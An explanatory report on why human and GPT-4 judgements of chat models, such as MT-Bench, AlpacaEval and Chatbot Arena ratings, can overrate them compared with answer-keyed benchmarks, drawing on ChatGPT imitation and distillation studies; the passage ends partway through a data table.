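# Why open-ended judgements by people or GPT-4 can overrate chat models, and why to combine them with standard benchmarks

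## How are chat models scored, and what would it mean to overrate one?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model that a developer has trained to answer questions and follow instructions in conversation. Researchers can score one on a standard benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, by counting how many it gets right. Or they can ask a judge, either a person or another strong model such as GPT-4, how good its answers are or which of two is better. A verdict like this, made without an answer key, is an open-ended judgement, and a language model that gives one is a model judge. The two methods sometimes disagree badly. In 2023 researchers found that models trained to copy ChatGPT impressed human judges almost as much as ChatGPT did, but did far worse than ChatGPT on tests with known answers.

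Every chat model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next bit of text in a huge collection of documents. If you type a question into a base model, it may return more questions, because that is how a list of questions usually continues. Developers fix this by fine-tuning, which means training the base model further on a much smaller set of examples. Stanford CRFM built *Alpaca* (2023), for example, by using OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to expand 175 human-written instructions and answers to 52,000, then fine-tuning Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on the result. Many developers also add preference optimisation, which trains the model to give the kind of answer that judges prefer. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) uses "post-training" for all training after the base stage.

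### One conversation, two kinds of score

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give an example with both kinds of task. They asked the same two questions of LLaMA-13B, a base model, and Vicuna-13B, a chat model they made by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on user-shared conversations.

The opening question comes from a standard benchmark, MMLU. It is a multiple-choice question with four options, about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market. Vicuna correctly chose option A, that the money supply will increase. Scoring the answer takes no judgement, because a program compares the chosen option with the answer key and records a 1 or a 0. The average over all the questions is the model's accuracy. On all of MMLU, LLaMA-13B got 47.0% and Vicuna-13B got 52.1%, while random guessing would get about 25%.

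The follow-up question, "How does it affect my daily life? Give 3 examples," has no answer key. LLaMA gave three nearly identical examples about increasing the money supply, while Vicuna wrote three tidy paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as the judge, picked Vicuna's answer and described it as relevant and accurate.

Most people would pick Vicuna too, but its first example wrongly has mortgage and car-loan rates going up when the Fed buys bonds. Buying bonds pushes their price up and their yield down, so borrowing normally gets cheaper. The verdict is still fair as a comparison, since LLaMA's answer was useless, but "Vicuna is better" doesn't show that Vicuna made a mistake.

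### From verdicts to numbers

GPT-4's task there was pairwise comparison. The standard prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for it lists accuracy as one of six considerations, alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must write a short explanation and then output A, B or a tie. Because model judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers ran each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

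The simplest score based on such verdicts is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed opponent's. AlpacaEval computes a win rate over 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. For each instruction, the judge outputs a probability that the model's answer is the better one, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities, times 100 (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). A model compared with itself gets 50%.

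A win rate means very little unless you know the opponent. The original AlpacaEval compared every model with text-davinci-003, and version 2.0 replaced it with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has a win rate of 15.8% and Alpaca-7B has 2.6%. The 15.8% doesn't mean that GPT-4 gave a bad answer five times out of six. AlpacaEval's makers warn on its website that its instructions are mostly simple and that it is not a comprehensive or gold-standard test of ability.

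In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a mark, usually from 1 to 10. Grading 20 models this way takes 20 judgements per question, whereas comparing every pair takes 190. The main example is MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced. It has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, maths, coding and roleplay. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each turn out of 10, and a model's score is the mean of its 160 marks. LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, Vicuna-13B 6.39, GPT-3.5 7.94 and GPT-4 itself 8.99.

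The drawback of a mark out of 10 is that the judge has to keep a standard in mind from one answer to the next. Zheng and colleagues expected such marks to miss small differences and to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. There is still a case for absolute marks, because a pairwise win shows which answer was better but not whether either was good. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) lists absolute marks among its three requirements for evaluating how well models follow instructions.

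### Ratings from many votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, asks the public to judge models. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the left one, the right one, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in the site's first nine months. They chose pairwise voting because a crowd that size can't share a marking scheme. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model goes on the leaderboard.

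Arena voters compare two models, but the "both are bad" button also lets them make an absolute judgement, so their votes can be used to test whether standards change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% overall. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. So people became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. Absolute ratings from different years probably aren't comparable, and pairwise results are more stable.

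Turning all these votes into one ranking takes some statistics, because many pairs of models have met only a few times or never. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every model i a strength θi and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and the stronger model's probability of winning approaches 1 as the difference in strength grows. A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding the same amount to every strength θ doesn't change the probabilities, so a rating only shows how a model compares with the others in the pool.

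Arena publishes the strengths on the scale of Elo ratings, which come from chess. If Ri and Rj are the two ratings, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Ri − Rj)/400))

The Elo scale uses the same curve in different units, with one unit of θ equal to about 174 points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10). A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) is 0.64. A 200-point lead gives 76% and a 400-point lead 91%. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) describes the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000. That is right for strengths on the base-10 curve, but applying it to the exponential formula above gives 56% for a 100-point lead instead of 64%.

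The site first used Elo's original procedure, which adjusts both competitors' ratings after each match. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced that it was moving to Bradley–Terry because this method gave much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals.

Arena's overview page from 2026 rates Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and Granite 4.1 8B, a small open model from IBM, at 1306. By the formula, a 200-point gap means that the small model would still win about one vote in four. This may be partly because many prompts are easy. When Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming and 53% on film recommendations. A rating averages over whatever mix of prompts people submit. It also reduces each model to a single number,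 which can't represent circular preferences. Feuer and colleagues point out that such preferences between texts are possible, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

Arena-Hard was designed to keep realistic prompts and drop easy ones. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and used GPT-4 Turbo to check each for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. They kept prompts with at least six of these qualities and sampled 500 from 250 topics. For each prompt, a judge model works out its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an early GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It does this with the answers in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgements per tested model. A Bradley–Terry model converts these into a win rate. The harder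 prompts separate the models better. Among 20 leading models of early 2024, Arena-Hard distinguished 87% of pairs with confidence, compared with 23% for MT-Bench.

On the other side are the standard benchmarks, and four of them matter most here:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams.
- Natural Questions has real queries from Google's search engine, with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia.
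- GSM8K has grade-school maths word problems, and only the final number counts.
- HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks, and a program runs the model's code against tests.

### What would count as overrating

It is reasonable to measure which answers people prefer, because some prompts, such as a request for a blog post about Hawaii, have no correct answer, and people who use a chat model have to read what it writes. Experts also disagree about which answer is better. When Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to re-judge Arena votes with the help of a search engine, pairs of experts still differed on 10% to 20% of them, mostly because the prompt had no single right answer. Standard benchmarks can also miss differences that any user would notice at once. LLaMA-13B is only five points behind Vicuna-13B on MMLU, but it can barely hold a conversation.

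In this report, a judged score overrates a model when it implies more ability, or a smaller gap to a stronger model, than tests with known answers show. It is a mistake to treat preference as a measure of knowledge or correctness. Overrating can happen in three ways, and the evidence for each differs.

A judge can overrate a model by accepting or praising an answer that contains a mistake, as GPT-4 did with the mortgage rates. Somebody has to check the claims in individual answers to find these cases, because the totals don't show them.

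Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Vicuna-7B on only about 3,000 conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from the base model's 2.74 to 5.95, closing 62% of the gap to GPT-3.5's 7.94. Its MMLU accuracy rose from 35.2% to 37.3%, closing only 6% of the gap. The comparison is rough because the two scales have different units, and much of the MT-Bench gain is real because the model had learned to answer people. But a reader who concluded from the MT-Bench scores that the small model knew three-quarters as much as GPT-3.5 would be badly wrong.

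**Which model is weaker depends on the test.** That same Vicuna-7B beats Alpaca-13B on MT-Bench, 5.95 to 4.53, but loses on MMLU, 37.3% to 48.1%. On TruthfulQA, a standard benchmark about common misconceptions, Vicuna-7B is slightly ahead, 0.32 to 0.30. So the reversal is about the broad knowledge that MMLU covers, and a buyer who wanted a pleasant conversation might be right to choose Vicuna.

A judge can make one of these errors without the others. If GPT-4 overlooks mistakes equally often in every model's answers, the ranking may still be correct. Developers often defend a judged benchmark by how closely its ranking matches Chatbot Arena's. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 for a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length. That is good evidence that the benchmark puts models in roughly the order that Arena's voters would. But a rank correlation doesn't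 measure the distances between models, so it can't show that a gap is too small. It also can't reveal a mistake that GPT-4 and the voters both missed.

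## Why did copies of ChatGPT look almost as good as the original?

In March and April 2023, three groups of university researchers released cheap chat models that seemed to come close to OpenAI's. Each group made an imitation model by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA mostly on text that OpenAI's models had written, then asked people or GPT-4 to compare the models' answers.

Stanford CRFM made the first of these models, Alpaca, for less than $600. In a blind comparison judged by the five students who had built it, Alpaca beat text-davinci-003, the model it copied, by 90 wins to 89. The students warned that the test was small and noticed that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than the original. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma.

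The best-known claim is from LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which credits Vicuna-13B with more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality but describes the evaluation in a note as "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 read both models' answers to 80 questions and gave each answer a mark out of 10. Vicuna's marks totalled 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. But GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on only 45% of the questions.

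A ratio of totals hides those losses because even poor answers get a lot of marks. Compared with Vicuna, the untuned LLaMA-13B scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, which would make it 74% as good. On MT-Bench, LLaMA-13B scored only 41% as much as Vicuna, and Vicuna scored 80% as much as GPT-3.5. Vicuna's total also depended on its opponent. It scored 638 against ChatGPT and 704 against Alpaca, a bigger difference than the 55 points between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

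The third model was Koala, from the University of California, Berkeley. In *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) had about 100 crowd workers compare it with other models, and reported that it tied with or beat ChatGPT in over half of the cases. They suggested that small models could capture much of the performance of large ones if developers chose the training data carefully. They also saw Koala state falsehoods with great confidence, and wondered whether small models pick up the confident style of larger ones before their accuracy.

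By then many people in the technology industry believed that OpenAI and Google would soon have no advantage over free models. The Koala team and one more colleague tested that belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023). They trained a series of imitation models and scored them with both judges and standard benchmarks.

### How the researchers tested imitation

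The researchers varied the amount of ChatGPT output in the training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Separately, they varied the base model, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and models with more of them can generally store more knowledge. If imitation passes on ChatGPT's abilities, more imitation data should raise a model's scores even when the base model stays the same.

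Most of the models learned from a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers called ShareGPT-Mix. It included about 50,000 conversations users had posted on the ShareGPT website, 27,000 answers from an existing research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The requests ranged from market research to worldbuilding for a fantasy city of elves.

For comparison, the researchers tried targeted imitation, which copies ChatGPT on one kind of task. They took ten real question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, such as who plays a character in a TV series or when a film came out. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of the pairs and asked for similar ones, until they had 6,000.

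The human test used 255 prompts, filtered to remove any that closely resembled the training data. For each prompt, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 71 in total, saw two unlabelled answers in random order, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, and picked the better one or called them equal. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. The test cost about $5,000. GPT-4 judged answers to the same prompts using LMSYS's procedure for Vicuna.

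The standard benchmarks were MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval. The conference version of the paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), added GSM8K and a test of summarising news articles.

### What the judges and the benchmarks found

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This was a real improvement over the untuned LLaMA models, which had often failed to follow the instruction at all. But the ratings soon stopped rising as the researchers added more data.

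More of the broad data either made no difference or lowered scores on the question-answering, maths and coding benchmarks. The table gives percentage accuracy on Natural Questions and ROUGE-1 scores for news summaries. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. For the summarisation task, the targeted data was ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages from Reddit.

| Base model | Imitation data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
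|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

The 13B model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 20% to 15% after broad imitation. It rose from 20% to 27% after targeted imitation, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT.

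The 6,000 targeted examples probably contained few of the tested facts. Gudibande and colleagues think that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. LLaMA's original training used about a trillion tokens, so even 150 million tokens of imitation data adds only 0.015%. On this view, the targeted examples helped by showing LLaMA what sort of answer to give.

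The fall from 20% to 15% on Natural Questions may exaggerate how much the model forgot. The prompt asks for one or two words at most, and an answer counts only if it matches the key exactly. A model that has just learned from tens of thousands of long ChatGPT answers might know the right name but be marked wrong for putting it in a sentence. The researchers suggest that conversational training data conflicts with what these benchmarks require. MMLU is less prone to this problem because the scoring program takes the answer letter with the highest probability, whatever the model would have written. Broad imitation didn't raise accuracy on MMLU either, so the main finding doesn't depend on answer format.

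The news summaries are an exception. Broad imitation closed about a quarter of the gap between the 13B model's score and ChatGPT's, and it helped the 7B model almost as much as targeted imitation did. A summary needs no facts from outside the article, so a model can get better at summarizing just by learning to follow the prompt.

A better base model improved results on every measure. With the same kind of imitation data, benchmark accuracy and ratings from crowd workers and GPT-4 all rose steadily from GPT-2 to LLaMA 13B. GPT-2 is also older, so size isn't the only difference. The researchers advised open-source developers to work on base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's output. In 2023 they concluded that imitation was a false promise. In the milder 2024 version, they accepted that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic language, though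 it still "falls short" in many ways.

### What the copies had learned

To find out why the raters liked the imitation models, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers matched the style of ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. ChatGPT doesn't write the same thing twice, so they also compared two sets of its own answers to get a rough upper limit on the similarity.

| Measure | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
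|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

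With the most data, the imitation model was almost as consistent with ChatGPT in where it used lists as ChatGPT was with itself. Most of the changes in style came early. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% within the first 20 million tokens. This fits the crowd workers' ratings, which also levelled off quickly.

The paper illustrates the problem with a question about how the actor-critic method in machine learning improves on REINFORCE. Both methods train a program by trial and error. After each attempt, REINFORCE makes the program's choices in that attempt more likely if the total reward was high. The total depends a lot on luck, so learning is slow and erratic. Actor-critic adds a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect in each situation. Each choice is then judged by whether it turned out better or worse than expected, which removes much of the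 effect of luck.

ChatGPT's answer had an introduction, three numbered points and a closing summary, and it was mostly correct. The imitation model's answer had a similar structure and an equally confident tone, but the researchers called the whole answer inaccurate. For example, it claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. Anyone who had studied the subject would notice the error, but a crowd worker earning about $15 an hour would have to look it up, with nothing in the layout to suggest that they should.

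### How far the 70% can be trusted

"Equal or better" counts every tie in the imitation model's favour. Suppose, in a hypothetical comparison with ChatGPT, that the imitation model won 25% of the time, tied 45% and lost 30%. It would be equal or better 70% of the time despite losing more often than it won. By the same measure, ChatGPT would be equal or better 75% of the time.

The 70% figure doesn't show which model won more often, because it combines wins and ties and the paper doesn't report them separately. The imitation model lost the other 30% of comparisons. If 40% were ties, it also won 30%, and the two models were level. It was behind if there were more ties than that, and ahead if there were fewer.

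GPT-4 rated the copies lower than the crowd workers did. According to the researchers, it showed the same trends, with a slightly larger preference for ChatGPT. But the scales on the charts of GPT-4's verdicts stop at 40% and 50%, while the crowd workers' scale goes up to 80%. So GPT-4 can't have rated the imitation models as equal or better on much more than half of the prompts, a limit close to the 45% it gave Vicuna. Both kinds of judge found that more data didn't help and a better base model did, but they differed by about 20 points or more on how close the copies were.

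A bigger problem is that the judges and the benchmarks tested different things. The researchers took coding and non-English prompts out of the human test because crowd workers couldn't reliably check the answers. In a sample of real ShareGPT queries, 16% were about coding and 14% weren't in English, so the human test left out nearly a third of what people were asking ChatGPT. The raters also didn't see the code that failed on HumanEval or the answers to Natural Questions.

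This leaves two explanations for the high ratings. The raters may have overlooked mistakes, as the actor-critic example suggests. Or the 255 prompts may have been so easy that the imitation models made few mistakes. If a prompt asks for a birthday poem, a weak model's answer may be as good as ChatGPT's. Either way, the 70% is too high as a measure of the imitation models' general ability. Expert raters would help with the first problem and harder prompts with the second, and Gudibande and colleagues recommend both. They could have told the two explanations apart by checking the facts in the answers that the raters saw, but they don't report doing so.

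They list some weaknesses in their study. They didn't know what data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. It may have included some of the benchmark questions, which would inflate ChatGPT's scores. This could make the gap look too wide, but it can't explain why broad imitation failed to lift LLaMA above its own starting point. They also used only the simplest form of imitation, fine-tuning on whatever ChatGPT output is easy to collect. They thought it might work better to use ChatGPT's judgements as a training signal or to choose the training prompts more cleverly.

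### What distillation has changed since

The strongest later evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. When the teacher is a reasoning model, that output includes its working, which gives the student far more to learn from than a finished answer alone.

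*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and six students, which the company made by fine-tuning open models on 800,000 samples from R1. The students had no further training. The table gives their accuracy, in per cent, on a school maths competition (AIME 2024), other competition maths (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming contest problems (LiveCodeBench).

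| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32B model with reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32B student scored within 10 points of its teacher on every test, all of which were graded with answer keys or by running the code. It also did much better than a 32B model that DeepSeek had trained without a teacher, using reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. In 2023, by contrast, imitation had closed "little to none" of the gap with ChatGPT.

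DeepSeek's comparison omits the open models' scores before distillation, although the company reports that the students beat the ordinary chat versions of the same models. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) says other studies have also omitted these scores. Without them, readers can't tell how much a student gained from its teacher. If Gudibande and colleagues had left out the untuned LLaMA, the broad imitation model's 15% on Natural Questions would have looked like getting halfway to ChatGPT, even though the untuned LLaMA scored higher.

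A student model's success can be narrow. The 1.5B student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but 16 points lower on both the science and the programming questions. In a small experiment reported in *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a 9B student on five different datasets, with one run for each. The five resulting models scored within 1.6 points of each other on three general tests but differed by over 60 points on coding. These results resemble the 2023 finding that targeted imitation works better than broad imitation. Whether distillation can transfer general knowledge remains open, because DeepSeek reported no test of factual recall for its students.

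Relatively few examples turned out to be enough for skills like maths. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes s1-32B, whose developers used just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. It beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by up to 27% on competition maths. *RLKD* (2025) reports that another 32B student needed 17,000 examples to come close to o1-preview in maths and coding. These students had much stronger base models than LLaMA 13B, and their examples all targeted the kind of problem they would face. These results fit the theory that fine-tuning brings out abilities a base model already has.

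Other experiments show that it can do more than that. To find out what a model is capable of, researchers can let it try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. By this measure, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a 7B student of R1 could solve problems that its base model couldn't. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) also found that R1's student scored higher than its base model, whose score levelled off at 56.7% even with 512 attempts per problem. But a student that learned R1's patterns of reasoning without new knowledge became more accurate on a single attempt and no more capable over many. The first paper attributes the gains of R1's students to new ways of reasoning, while the second attributes them to new knowledge.

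Student models still copy their teacher's style. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a distilled model often writes words like "wait" and "maybe" as it works, while a model trained by reinforcement learning alone almost never does. Sometimes these words are imitation without useful reasoning. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes students that repeat themselves and reconsider for so long that they never give an answer. A human judge might well be impressed by how careful such a response seems, but it would earn no credit on a benchmark that scores the final answer.

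Benchmark scores also have some noise. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), repeated runs of DeepSeek's 32B student on AIME 2024 scored from 60% to 80%, or 18 to 24 correct answers on a test of only 30 problems. The average was about 71%, close to DeepSeek's figure. The student's 26-point lead over the model without a teacher is too big to be due to chance, though a five-point lead from a single run could easily be.

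The 2023 conclusion about imitation was therefore too sweeping. It still describes what happened when researchers fine-tuned a weak base model on a broad mix of ChatGPT's conversations. But imitation can close most of the gap on some kinds of problem if the base model is strong and the training data includes worked reasoning for those problems.

These studies hardly test the conclusion about judging, because they score the students with answer keys rather than raters. *DeepSeek-R1* does contain one useful comparison, between two models that DeepSeek made from the same base. V3 is an ordinary chat model, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They scored about the same on MMLU (88.5% for V3 and 88.8% for R1-Zero), but on AIME 2024, a maths competition, R1-Zero got 77.9% and V3 got 39.2%. On AlpacaEval, though, V3's win rate was 70.0%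 and R1-Zero's was 24.7%. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so it was reasonable to mark them down. But anyone choosing a model for maths by win rate would have picked the weaker one.

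## Does the gap appear in other studies?

Gudibande and colleagues used one broad mix of training data, one group of crowd workers and one set of prompts, so their result could have been specific to that set-up. Three other groups scored fine-tuned models with both model judges and standard benchmarks. In each study, some of the judges' scores ranked models differently from the benchmarks, or rose sharply while the benchmarks barely moved. Unlike Gudibande and colleagues, two of these groups also found that more training data raises benchmark scores. A 2026 study found that model judges can rank models by accuracy quite well when the questions have definite answers.

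### Twelve datasets and one base model

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of twelve public instruction datasets. People wrote the answers in some datasets, and OpenAI's models wrote them in others. The researchers kept the chat format and training settings the same, so any difference in scores should come from the data.

The researchers also made two mixtures, one containing only human-written data and the other adding three datasets with answers from OpenAI's models. They trained LLaMA models of four sizes, from 7B to 65B, on each mixture and on ShareGPT conversations alone. The models trained on the second mixture are called Tülu.

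They measured open-ended performance with AlpacaEval, using GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. The table shows the resulting win rates alongside scores on three of their five ability benchmarks, all in per cent. They used a sample of 200 GSM8K problems and counted a HumanEval task as solved if any of ten attempts passed.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
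|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT 7B | 62.4 | 44.5 | 9.5 | 21.2 |
| ShareGPT 13B | 70.5 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
| ShareGPT 65B | 73.6 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| Tülu 7B | 48.6 | 44.8 | 25.0 | 29.1 |
| Tülu 65B | 61.8 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 49.4 |
| Human-written data only, 65B | 43.4 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 44.6 |
| ChatGPT | 83.6 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 88.4 |

The 13B ShareGPT model had a win rate of 70.5%, against 61.8% for the 65B Tülu model, which is five times as large. But the 65B Tülu scored higher on all five ability benchmarks and solved more than twice as many maths problems. Even the 7B ShareGPT model had a slightly higher win rate than the 65B Tülu, although it solved fewer than one in ten of the maths problems.

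The win rate also depended only weakly on the size of the base model. Among the ShareGPT models, going from 7B to 65B multiplied the GSM8K score by six but added only 11 points to the win rate. The win rate could have risen further, since ChatGPT's was another 10 points higher.

Two of the datasets, Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, have the same 52,002 instructions but different answers. Alpaca's answers were written by text-davinci-003 and average 65 tokens, while GPT4-Alpaca's were written by GPT-4 and average 162. Training the 13B model on GPT4-Alpaca instead of Alpaca raised its win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%. Its scores rose by about two points on MMLU and seven on both GSM8K and HumanEval, but fell by eight on TyDiQA, a test of reading comprehension in 11 languages. So GPT-4's answers made the model somewhat better at maths and coding, but by much less than the win rate suggests.

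GPT-4 wasn't always more generous than human judges. The students who built Alpaca had rated it level with text-davinci-003. When Wang and colleagues trained their own 7B version on the same data and tested it on a larger set of prompts, GPT-4 gave it a win rate of 21.4% against text-davinci-003.

### What the high win rates had in common

Across the 13B models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between win rate and the average number of unique tokens in an answer. This measure counts each distinct token once, so it is high for answers that are both long and varied.

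A follow-up test used a dummy judge, a program that ignores the question and picks whichever answer has more unique tokens. The win rates it gave were generally higher than GPT-4's, but the two sets of scores lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.91). A rule that takes no account of what the answers mean could therefore reproduce most of the variation in GPT-4's scores.

The three datasets with the longest answers, averaging 162 tokens or more, gave win rates of 58% to 71%. The other nine averaged 91 tokens or fewer, and none gave a win rate above 22%. Some of this correlation between length and win rate must reflect real quality, because a model that has learned to answer in one line will often be unhelpful when somebody asks for a travel blog post. The correlation doesn't show that GPT-4 judged answers by length alone, and the researchers don't think it did. Open Assistant, a human-written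 dataset, is an exception to the pattern, with longer answers than GPT4-Alpaca (213 tokens against 162) but a lower win rate (58.1% against 63.1%).

The correlation shows that a high win rate in this study was weak evidence of ability, because models could get one by writing long and varied answers. It doesn't separate length from quality. That would require changing one while holding the other fixed, which a comparison of finished models can't do.

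Wang and colleagues point out that comparing every model with text-davinci-003 may favour those that happen to avoid its weaknesses.

### Expert raters saw more of the gap

Wang and colleagues also recruited 18 raters, all researchers at the Allen Institute for AI or students at the University of Washington. The raters judged pairs of answers to 332 prompts without knowing which models had written them, and were encouraged to check claims with Google. They first decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it did what the prompt asked, had no significant errors and didn't repeat itself. Then they said which answer was more helpful, and whether it was slightly or clearly better.

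The experts' verdicts mostly agreed with the benchmarks. They rated the 65B Tülu above the 7B version and found a substantial gap between the 65B Tülu and ChatGPT. This counts against the claim in the paper's abstract that neither model nor human preferences reflect the differences in ability that benchmarks expose. The evidence for that claim is much stronger for GPT-4's preferences than for the experts'.

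The experts were more educated than the crowd workers in the ChatGPT imitation study, had a search engine and were told to look for errors. They also judged different models on different prompts. We therefore can't tell from the comparison which of these differences affected the judgements, or conclude that experts see through style and crowd workers don't.

In one case, GPT-4's preferences and human ratings of acceptability ranked two models in opposite orders. GPT-4 gave the 7B Tülu a higher win rate than the 65B model trained only on human-written data, 48.6% to 43.4%, but human raters found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often. The 65B model also scored higher on all five benchmarks, including maths, where it solved 60% of the problems and the 7B model solved 25%. Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence that pairwise comparison can miss a model's deficiencies.

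The contrast is suggestive, but the two evaluations used different judges and prompts, and asked the judges different questions. No human rater compared these two models directly. People might also have preferred the 7B Tülu's answers while rating fewer of them acceptable, because an acceptable answer can still be dull.

The experts agreed with each other 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. They agreed 72% of the time on which answer was better, with half a point when only one of them called a tie. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the second question had more options. Wang and colleagues conclude from this much disagreement that earlier human evaluations with few prompts may not have been reliable.

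### More conversations raised MMLU but not MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a more direct test of the effect of data in one of its tables. The 3,000 conversations that raised LLaMA-7B's MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 were the smallest of three training sets that Zheng and colleagues made from ShareGPT. To choose those 3,000, they took conversations with at least three turns written by GPT-4, sorted them into 3,000 clusters and kept the most central conversation from each. The second set had the first turn of every conversation, and the third had the conversations in full.

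| Data used to fine-tune LLaMA-7B | Tokens | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
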